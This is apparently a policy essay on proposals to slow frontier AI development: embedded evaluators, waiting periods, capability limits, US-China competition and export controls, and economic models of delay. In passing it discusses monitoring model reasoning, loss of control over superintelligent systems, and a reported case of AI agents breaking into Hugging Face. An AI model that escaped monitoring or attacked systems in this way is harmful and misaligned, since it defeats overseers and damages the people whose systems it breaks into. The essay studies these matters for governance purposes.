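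OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, and the September accord with the White House commits six companies to independent outside evaluation. Zvi thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet provided access truly like an employee's.

Amodei's precedent for this is banking. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares its system to regulators stationing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Those inspectors see a bank's records as its staff produce them, without waiting for a finished report. An evaluator inside an AI company could similarly notice that a promised safeguard was switched off during a test, which nobody could learn from the company's published documents.

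Unlike bank inspectors, who work for a regulator, METR is a nonprofit whose access depends on an invitation. Experts told Reuters they were concerned about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He still prefers six to none, and thinks the test will be whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models improve.

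Amodei's proposed law would address the first weakness better than the second. Companies could no longer withdraw access when a report embarrassed them, and the government could act on what the evaluators found. But carrying out the law would also take many more people who understand frontier models and don't work for the companies that build them.

### Altman and Brockman's limits on superintelligence

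A few hours after Amodei published his five principles, Altman and Brockman published an essay through OpenAI. They propose two principles for common standards among AI developers. The first would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could rise over time. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds.

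The second principle is close to Amodei's fifth. The first goes further, because it would restrict even an AI that had no alignment problems. Altman and Brockman argue that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", even if it is perfectly aligned. A perfectly aligned system would stay under control if its users wanted it to, but they might be unable to confirm that it was aligned. They might also approve its recommendations without understanding them, until they were no longer really making the decisions.

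They favor measuring capability with perplexity and other evaluations together. Because more capable models have become harder to monitor, they want the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. OpenAI's current safeguards depend heavily on monitoring models' reasoning, which is useless if nobody can interpret it.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman do not say in their essay where the first limit should be, who would verify that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. They give governments no specific role, whereas Amodei wants the law to decide. This may be a matter of emphasis, since OpenAI argued in June that democratic governments should make the rules. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises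 AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

Pachocki has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. According to Diario TI, outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from the company's internal code. A lower perplexity shows that a model predicts text better than an older model did, but not how far it exceeds a person at planning or persuasion, so a limit "relative to people" would need other tests. Even so, Amodei welcomed OpenAI's figures as a step toward a common measure.

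### Whether companies could get around the rules

Amodei's waiting period applies to models with significantly greater capabilities, and someone has to decide what counts as significant. If the law set the threshold at a five-point gain on a capability index, a company could avoid ever having to wait by making each model four points better than the last. Regulators could prevent this by measuring each model against the last one that had completed a wait, so that a second four-point gain would bring the total to eight and require a wait. They would still need an index that companies could not easily manipulate.

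Companies could also manipulate when the wait starts. Anthropic counts its 14 days from the end of training, but a company could keep training a model for months while using an earlier version to help with research. A law would probably have to cover those earlier versions too.

The exemption for safety work is harder to police. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both better aligned and more capable as a product. Researchers who develop such a method with a new model during the wait could honestly call the work either safety or capability research.

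Embedded evaluators are the best available answer to these problems because they could see which models the researchers use and what they use them for. Outsiders who can see only a data center's power consumption could not enforce a rule about the purpose of research. So the waiting period depends on the third principle, and on having enough evaluators to follow the work of thousands of people and far more AI agents.

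Zvi has similar doubts about risk assessments. He cannot see how to specify a report that a company such as xAI or Meta could not game if it wanted to, and he thinks Anthropic could game one too. He notes that Anthropic has already written one framework to satisfy California's Senate Bill 53 alongside the policy it actually follows. He is not much impressed by mandatory testing either, because the major companies already test their models and let outsiders test them. He cares whether a bad result has consequences. The power to block a model would create them if the authorities were willing to use it against a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

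Lifland supports the first three principles but doubts that rules based on proving safety are the right way to set the pace now. He prefers caps on the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Inspectors can count chips and hours more easily than they can judge whether a safeguard is good enough. But a simple cap would slow a careful company as much as a careless one, while Amodei's thresholds would reward a company for improving its safeguards.

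### The power to block a model

Critics on the other side fear that the government would have too much power. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who thinks Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also thinks that rules only companies with many lawyers can afford to follow would let established companies keep newcomers out.

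The worry about officials is reasonable, because an agency that can stop a training run or extend a wait could use that power to punish a company that had displeased the government, and could cite secret evidence of danger as its reason. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Officials would still have to use judgment under such a process. Lifland thinks disputes about whether a model is too risky are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would give the government the power anyway, because he trusts the companies even less to weigh their own profits against the public's safety.

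Amodei's rules would exempt small companies until they approached the frontier, which weakens the objection about newcomers. But a young company would then face the full burden just as it was becoming a serious competitor, with fewer staff than Anthropic or Google to write assessments and support evaluators. The law could reduce that burden by having the government pay for tests and evaluators.

### How much time safety needs

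No version of these rules is strict enough for people who want a halt. A waiting period would slow companies' progress toward the superintelligence that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute opposes, but wouldn't stop it. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume research only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind.

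Zvi asks Amodei to separate his reasons for rejecting a pause. If the only obstacle is that authoritarian states would carry on, Amodei could support a pause that included them. If he would oppose even that pause, he should argue that AI's benefits and the prospects for building it safely are sufficient reasons on their own. Amodei gives all three reasons together, so it is hard to tell which would have to change for him to support a pause.

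Much of this disagreement comes from different estimates of how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of alignment work. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, and that no American lead is long enough to allow them without a deal with China. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months, so even the year or two he hopes for could use up all of it unless China also slowed down or the United States extended its lead.

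## The case for speed from rivalry with China

The Trump administration's main reason for rejecting a slowdown is that China could take the lead in AI. The argument has five premises:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain decisive economic and military power.
2. China is close behind the United States.
3. China would not slow down if the United States did.
4. An American slowdown would therefore give up the lead.
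5. A Chinese lead would be worse than the added risk of developing AI quickly.

Anyone who accepts all five should want the United States to keep going even if the insiders are right about the danger, though supporters of the argument often also call the insiders' warnings exaggerated.

Vice President JD Vance made an early version of this argument in February 2025, when he told an AI summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". He also warned other countries against AI partnerships with authoritarian governments. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for pacing, reporters in Doonbeg, Ireland, asked Trump about it. He answered that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He added that people who wanted guardrails were "bringing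 up things that won't happen". That is a separate argument, and if it were right, the argument about China would be unnecessary. On 26 September, the day after China's president, Xi Jinping, ended a state visit to Washington, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes Trump adviser David Sacks as saying the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts."

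### What a lead would be worth

The first premise is hard to test because no country has yet had a large enough lead in AI to show what it can do with one. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small advantage in frontier models would turn into military domination, when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter.

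One answer comes from the insiders' own argument about AI research. If each AI helps build a better one, a small lead could grow until it outweighed everything else. Bauschard replies that an AI that powerful might not stay under American control. The case for decisive power is therefore most convincing when a fast pace is most dangerous.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent makes a more modest claim. In The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026), he calls American AI companies "our shield" against foreign AI, because their models can help to defend against attacks by other countries' models. This only requires the lead to give defenders some time. 80,000 Hours expects China to match Anthropic's Mythos, the first model to raise serious national security concerns, within months of its creation. Suppose that the lead is six months and that power companies and hospitals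 need four months to repair the weaknesses a new American model finds. They finish two months before a Chinese model can find the same weaknesses. If the lead shrinks to three months, they finish a month too late. (The repair time is illustrative.)

Such a shield works only if defenders can use the new models, and it does not protect against the models themselves, as when American AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

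### How close China is

Published estimates of the American lead range from about four months to a year. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates both the actual lead and how large it would be if Chinese companies could not learn from American ones.

| Estimate | Gap | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | About 4 months | Open models, compared with the frontier |
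| AISI, July 2026 | 4–7 months | Cyber tasks |
| 80,000 Hours | 6.5 months | Chinese and American scores on dozens of tests |
| ChinaTalk | 6–7 months | China's overall lag |
| ChinaTalk | 13–14 months | The lag if China couldn't follow American companies closely |
| Amodei | Rarely more than 6–12 months | His own judgment of the lead over Chinese models |

Epoch AI's figure is about models' openness, not their nationality, but it is still quite informative about China because Chinese companies release most of the leading open models. Tests of public models can understate the American lead because they miss unreleased ones, such as Mythos in the months when Anthropic held it back. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but outsiders know little about them.

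None of these estimates suggests that China has already caught up or that the United States leads by several years. The second premise is well supported.

The gap in computing power is much larger, though its size is uncertain. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts American AI computing power at about nine times China's, while 80,000 Hours puts it at roughly 16 times. The Decoder reports that Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that the Chinese company Huawei's chips will provide only 4% as much computing power in 2026 as those of Nvidia, the leading American chipmaker. That figure leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and the American chips that China already has. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate that China was investing heavily in energy, talent and computing, and meaningfully lagged only in computing.

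China does so well with so few chips partly because it is behind. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who faces less wind by riding just behind the leader. These companies can train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. They can also copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, read posts by those companies' researchers, and use smuggled chips or stolen secrets. ChinaTalk's two figures imply that these advantages roughly halve China's lag.

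### Whether slowing down would give up the lead

In the simplest case, China keeps its present pace whatever the United States does. Each month of delay then shortens the US lead by a month. The table shows how many months of the lead would remain, and a negative number means China would be ahead.

| Delay to American progress | Lead of 6 months | Lead of 12 months | Lead of 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
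| 6 weeks | 4.5 | 10.5 | 22.5 |
| 6 months | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| 1 year | −6 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 years | −18 | −12 | 0 |

If the United States alone delayed for the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, it would lose any lead of six to 12 months and in most cases fall well behind China. Pacing on that scale therefore requires either China's participation or a wider lead. Amodei says a coordinated strategy could provide the time without sacrificing the American lead, but coordination among American companies alone would not be enough.

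Smaller measures delay progress much less. In the earlier example of a 90-day wait and 120-day generations, a company whose research continues at 80% of its normal speed during the wait loses about 48 days of progress a year, so a six-month lead would last nearly four years. If research runs at only 25% of normal speed during the wait, the same lead would last about 17 months.

The table also assumes that American progress does nothing for China. If Chinese companies depend on American ones, an American delay will slow them too. Let r be the share of the delay that carries over to China. Then

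remaining lead = present lead − delay × (1 − r)

With r = 0.5, a one-year delay shortens the lead by six months instead of 12. Nobody has measured r, and it probably depends on how the United States slows down. ChinaTalk expects limits on American companies' computing power or research methods to erase a substantial part of the lead, but probably not all of it. If companies kept developing models but delayed their release, Chinese companies would have less to copy and the real gap might widen. But development, which most insiders want to slow, would continue as fast as before.

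China would also have less to copy from other countries as it caught up, and nothing once it reached the frontier. This makes it less likely that China would pull far ahead, though it could still match the leader.

ChinaTalk adds that each step up in capability requires several times as much computing power as the last, so giving up some computers costs less progress than one might expect. Suppose that the effective computing power behind frontier models, counting better methods as well as more chips, grows tenfold each year. A company that gave up half its computers would then fall back by

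log 2 / log 10 = 0.30 years, or 3.6 months.

The growth rate is illustrative, and the company would also run fewer experiments, which could slow its later progress. Even so, 3.6 months would be more than half of a six-month lead.

Parrack thinks the United States can risk pacing because its main advantage is computing power, not a few months' lead in research. As AI takes over more of the research, extra computers do the work of extra researchers, so the country with more of them could speed up again if it had to. He considers the objection that China could pool its computers while American companies can't. If four American companies shared a nine-to-one advantage equally, each would still have more computing power than all of China, but only 2.25 times as much. Parrack's argument also depends on keeping advanced chips out of China.

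### Whether China would slow down

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". A newspaper's commentary is not a government decision, but the complaint has some basis, because Amodei wants democracies to coordinate with one another and to keep restricting China's chip supply while asking China to cooperate.

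An equal slowdown would also favor the leader. If China is six months behind and both countries halve their pace, China will need 12 months to reach the present American level. Beijing would probably want something in return for agreeing. Access to better chips is an obvious request, and it is the concession Amodei and many members of Congress least want to make.

Xi's own statements are more favorable to cooperation on safety. When he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called for the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But he did not offer to slow development.

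China already regulates AI products closely. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies whose public services could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. Rules on services that imitate human interaction took effect in July 2026. But the 2023 rules exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so they restrict deployment much more than development.

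This partly answers Hanania, who asks in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?* why a government so willing to use force against potential harms hasn't tried to slow AI research. Beijing does control what AI tells the public. It may not share the insiders' fears about systems still in the laboratory, or it may share them but not want to stop while it is behind.

Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, is more hopeful. He told Information Age (*Trump doubles down on AI amid calls for slowdown*, 2026) that keeping AI under control is in everyone's interest, including the Chinese Communist Party's. Senator Sanders wants the two presidents to negotiate a treaty that would pause AI and ban superintelligence. But a shared interest doesn't guarantee an agreement, for the same reason it doesn't stop AI companies from racing.

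The evidence supports a weaker version of the third premise. China has shown no sign that it would slow down just because the United States did. Nobody knows what it would do if offered a verified agreement on terms it considered fair, because the United States has not proposed one.

### Amodei's answer and the three export bills

Amodei accepts that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a surprisingly advanced model in January 2025, he argued that chip controls were needed to stop China from taking "a commanding lead on the global stage", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'*. But he concludes that the United States should widen its own lead by making it harder for China to catch up, then give up part of that lead to develop AI more slowly.

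In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in both developing and deploying AI. The company wants to limit distillation and stop China from getting computing power through smuggling and foreign data centers. HODL FM quotes its estimate that acting now might "lock in a 12-24 month lead". A lead at the top of that range would leave room for a one-year delay. But the forecast comes from a company that would profit from weaker Chinese competitors, and the lead depends on enforcement that has failed in the past.

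Congress is close to passing three bills that would tighten the controls, as part of the annual law that authorizes defense spending. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes what they would do.

- The AI Overwatch Act would stop companies from selling China chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. It also aims to keep Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centers.
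- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would further restrict the chipmaking machines that foreign companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan can sell to China. American officials would first negotiate with allied governments, and the administration would then have to impose controls on companies in those countries.

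Lawmakers have softened the Match Act. An earlier draft would have banned companies from servicing restricted machines already in China, while the current one requires them to get American permission. The AI Overwatch Act has changed too. The version introduced in the House would have given Congress 30 days to block certain export licenses (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

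On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott became the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to put the bills in the final defense package. Both chambers still had to pass the package, but Congress has passed a defense authorization every year for half a century. Trump had not endorsed the three bills by early November, although the White House had added the provisions on foreign data centers to the AI Overwatch Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

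The Commerce Department has already acted on remote access. Since 19 November, it has required a license for certain chip shipments to foreign data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The administration therefore combines fast development at home with limits on China's access to chips. Amodei disagrees with it mainly about fast development.

Critics of the bills think they will backfire. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares them to a 1998 law he voted for, which put communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He sees the same thing happening with chips, since Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

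Controls probably encouraged some of that growth, but demand for AI chips has grown almost everywhere. China has also ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced that the United States allows it to buy. Bessent attributes this to China's efforts to build its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, looser controls would not necessarily win Chinese customers back. The satellite comparison is more worrying over the long term, because controls could widen the American lead for several years and still leave China with an independent industry that Washington could no longer restrict.

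### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China's commerce ministry announced that the US and China held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a separate channel to communicate about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' announcements. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the AI Dialogue, but both describe their subject as AI's risks and benefits.

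In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in charge, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue contains no commitment to slow development.

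InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reported that the governments announced the incident channel without giving a starting date or specifying which incidents would count or what information they would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be one likely trigger. He says that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Otherwise, as the Hugging Face case suggests, a government could learn from the victim that its own country's AI agents had carried out an attack.

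It is unclear whether the next exchange took place in November as planned. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent had said that their meeting would advance the dialogue. But Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the exchange as scheduled for that month and did not report that it had happened. The presidents' conversation may have served as the exchange, or officials may have met without publicity.

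The Shenzhen meeting produced one agreement on AI. According to Bessent, the two presidents agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The agreement addresses a serious danger, but neither country has to slow down model training to comply.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most that present relations allow. He thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Anthropic similarly argues that a wider American lead would improve the chances of cooperation on safety. Tighter controls could also reduce those chances, since China may treat them as proof that Washington wants to keep it behind. So far the controls have not ended the talks. Xi called for cooperation on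 AI safety three days after the Commerce Department issued its remote access rule, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed.

### Why a slowdown would be hard to verify

An agreement on the pace of AI development would require far more openness than a channel for reporting incidents. Inspectors would have to know which models a company was training and whether it was using those models to build new ones. The most direct method would be to put foreign evaluators inside American and Chinese companies. Both governments would have reason to suspect them of spying, and anything the evaluators learned about a better training method could help the other side catch up.

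Counting chips is less intrusive. The tracking that the Chip Security Act would require could help locate American chips, but it wouldn't cover Huawei's. A chip's location also doesn't reveal what the chip is doing.

Verification doesn't have to be perfect if the leading country's lead is long enough to withstand some cheating. Suppose the United States and China agree to work at half speed, but China secretly continues at full speed. The United States then loses half a month of its lead every month. If the cheating takes six months to discover, a six-month lead shrinks to three months. A two-month lead would be gone after four months, and China would be ahead by the time the cheating was discovered.

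A wider lead would therefore make an agreement safer for the United States, which supports Amodei's combination of pacing and chip controls. But China has no lead to protect it if the United States cheats, so it would need faster or more reliable verification. The further behind China is, the riskier it is for it to trust an American promise.

### Weighing a Chinese lead against AI catastrophe

Even a costly slowdown could be worthwhile if it prevented something much worse. Let a be the amount by which pacing reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe, and q the amount by which it increases the chance of a Chinese lead. Let C and H be the harm each would do. Considering only these two dangers, pacing is better if

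a × C > q × H

Suppose that pacing reduces the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points and increases the chance of a Chinese lead by 20. Pacing is then better only if the catastrophe would be more than ten times as bad as the Chinese lead. Many people would accept that ratio for human extinction. Far fewer would accept it for a cyberattack that did hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. (These probabilities are illustrative.)

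The two dangers also overlap. A Chinese company could lose control of its AI just as an American one could, so someone who fears loss of control has reason to care which country would be more careful if it led. If an American company lost control of its AI because it was rushing to stay ahead, the United States would suffer the catastrophe without gaining the power its lead was supposed to bring.

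## The case for speed from AI's benefits, and what delay costs

The other main argument for speed is that advanced AI will make people healthier and richer, which would be a reason to hurry even if China had no AI industry. If its supporters are right, slowing AI down also harms people, because some will die or stay poor while they wait.

Trump expressed these hopes in broad terms in his July 2025 speech launching his AI Action Plan, transcribed in Rev's *Trump AI Action Plan*. He said AI could transform every field "from medicine to manufacturing to warfare and national defense". He granted that it brought peril as well as progress, but said this was no "reason for retreat from this new frontier". He was less sure that AI would dominate every industry, and said only that many brilliant people thought so.

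WPXI reported that Trump also sees AI as driving the stock market. Rising share prices mostly reflect the profits that investors expect from AI's growth, so counting them as a separate benefit would count much of the same money twice.

Insiders who favor pacing share many of these hopes. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly accelerate economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still wants to slow down, because he expects progress to seem fast even at a slower pace and thinks the extra time could make AI much safer. He and Trump disagree less about the benefits than about whether slowing down is worth it.

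### A test for delay

A delay is worth it if

fall in the probability of catastrophe × loss averted > benefits forgone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts the world's deaths at 170,000 a day, or roughly 60 million a year (Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*). Suppose that advanced AI would prevent 10% of them. A year's delay then costs 6 million lives. A catastrophe that killed everyone would cost about 8 billion, so the delay breaks even if it lowers the probability of that catastrophe by

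6 million / 8 billion = 0.00075, or 0.075 percentage points.

The 10% is only illustrative, and the answer changes in proportion to it.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost in a one-year delay | Break-even fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 million | 0.0075 points |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.075 points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.375 points |
| 100% | 60 million | 0.75 points |

Even if AI would prevent every death on Earth, delaying it by a year would be worth it if the delay lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey put that risk at about 10%. By that estimate, the delay would only have to remove about one-thirteenth of the risk.

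When the catastrophe is smaller, a delay has to reduce its probability by much more to save as many lives. If an engineered disease would kill 80 million people, the delay would have to lower its probability by 7.5 percentage points to save 6 million lives. If a cyberattack would kill fewer than 6 million, even a delay that was certain to prevent it would not save enough lives. People who find extinction far-fetched can therefore use the same test and reasonably decide against delay.

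The test also leaves out how long people live. Medicine only postpones death, and a cancer cure might give an 80-year-old ten more years, while extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. Counted in years of life, the break-even is lower:

(6 million × 10) / (8 billion × 40) = 0.019 percentage points.

If AI could stop aging, each person it saved might gain centuries of life. But a catastrophe would take those centuries from all 8 billion people, so the break-even would return to about 0.075 percentage points for the same share of deaths.

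Counting the interests of future people strengthens the case for delay. Extinction would prevent all later generations from living, while a cure that comes a year late would still reach nearly all of them. Anyone who gives those generations much weight should accept a long delay for even a very small reduction in the risk of extinction.

### Whether the extra time would make AI safer

All of this assumes that delay lowers the risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger, so models of pacing have to assume a figure.

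*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a 12-month pause that lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If the pause reduced the underlying danger by the same proportion in other cases, it would lower a 25% chance to about 10%, a 10% chance to 3.8%, and a 5% chance to 1.9%. These reductions are all far larger than the break-even figures above, but they aren't evidence that a pause works, because the model assumes it does.

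The chance of catastrophe also depends on who pauses. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) puts it at 6.7% if the leader and its rival both pause for 24 months. If only the leader pauses, it can wait at most 12 months before the rival overtakes it, and the chance of catastrophe is 29%.

Bostrom lists several ways a pause could make things worse. Development might move to less careful countries or secret programs. If chips and methods kept improving during the pause, capability could jump when it ended. Pausing too early could also make people unwilling to accept a later pause that would do more good. If delay raises the risk, it fails the test no matter how small AI's benefits are.

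Gan also estimates what AI's customers would lose if a company put safety research first. In his scenario, the company uses all its computers for safety research, then develops its models at the usual pace. Because its computing power quadruples every year, a company that starts a year late can do the same development with one-eighth of its computers instead of half. It can use many of the others to continue safety research.

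One version of this plan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is considerably less productive than in Gan's main estimate. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of it in the first two. If research is as productive as in the main estimate, the version with the smallest loss needs only 7.5 months of safety work at the start, and customers lose 4.1%. Gan took his main estimate from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures describe a scenario and are not a forecast.

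The initial loss is so large because the plan takes computers away from customers. A pause could instead move only the computers used for capability research into safety work, so nobody would lose service. One of the AI Futures Project's own options would use all of a company's computers to serve customers during the pause, which would improve service for a while.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

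How much risk of extinction would people accept in return for higher living standards? The Stanford economist Charles Jones studies this question in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023). In his simpler model, society decides how many years to run an advanced AI. Consumption grows at rate g while the AI runs, and each year brings a probability δ that it kills everyone. Society should keep running it until

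v(c*) = g/δ

Here c* is the level of consumption at which to stop, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts a year's consumption at about $40,000, so v is now about 6.

If g is 10% and δ is 1%, the right side of the equation is 10, and it makes sense to start. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so v rises until it reaches 10. How quickly that happens depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value.

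With γ = 1, living standards have to rise 55-fold before v reaches 10. That takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.01 × 40), or about one in three. With γ = 2, society stops after 4.5 years, accepting a 4% risk for a 57% rise in consumption. If δ is 2%, however, g/δ is only 5, which is already below 6, so society should never start. Jones made up both values of δ to show how much the answer depends on them.

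His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk when society adopts the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption immediately | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk. As Jones (2025) puts it in slides for a talk, "We do not need a 4th flat screen TV or a 3rd iphone." Longer life doesn't lose its value in the same way. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, which justifies a much larger risk. The case for speed is therefore stronger when it rests on medicine than on growth.

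Jones's model covers whether to use AI that carries a given risk, not whether to wait. He notes that it may be best to delay while the risk can still fall, then apply calculations like his to the remaining risk. Houlden (2024) extends the model in *‘The AI Dilemma’* to allow for pauses, and in results from corrected code dated August 2025, pausing is best in some cases.

The test for delay can also include growth by using his value of life. If v is 6, permanently losing x% of consumption is about as bad as an x/6% chance of dying now. If AI would raise yearly growth from 2% to 10%, a year's delay would make consumption about 7% lower in every later year. To be worthwhile, the delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 1.2 percentage points, which is 16 times the break-even reduction in the example with 6 million lives. If AI raised growth only from 2% to 3%, the required reduction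 would be about 0.16 points. Both figures somewhat overstate the loss from delay, because the people who lose the consumption would already be richer than people are today.

Growth of 10% would be extraordinary, since the American economy has grown about 2% a year per person for the past 150 years. Anyone who expects it should take the losses from delay seriously. But as Jones points out, people who expect AI to be that powerful often also have more reason to fear it.

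Society can also reduce AI risk by spending money instead of delaying development. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. In most of his scenarios, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even without counting the benefits to future generations.

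### Bostrom's best time for superintelligence

Bostrom rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. He compares it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He deliberately considers only people now alive, who on average have about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately would lengthen the average life if the risk of extinction, x, satisfied

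(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97.1%.

If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33.3%. Both figures compare launching now with never launching. Waiting is a third option, and Bostrom's formula for the best wait in years is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

The initial risk is p₀, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ (1/40) before the launch and m₁ (1/1,400) after a successful one. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best.

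| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Fast safety progress makes a long wait unnecessary, and very slow progress usually makes it pointless.

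But the formula overstates the harm of a short wait. Its death rate of 1/40 would mean 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, more than three times the number Bostrom gives. The actual rate is about 0.78%. With that rate, a risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year justifies waiting about 11 years instead of eight months. The best wait is probably between the two, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they grow older. The results also depend on how much people value the distant future. If they discount it by 3% a year, the best wait for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year rises from zero to 29 years.

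In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore suggests moving quickly toward superintelligence and then pausing, often for some months or a few years, before deploying it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei's proposed wait after each new model fits this advice better than Anthropic's delay in pretraining, which postpones the model that researchers would study. But Amodei thinks researchers can already learn a lot from today's models, which would make an earlier slowdown more useful than it is in Bostrom's model.

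The best launch time also differs from person to person. Young, healthy and comfortable people can wait longer than those who are old or sick, who may not survive a long delay, or those who are poor, who have less to lose. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually favor an earlier launch.

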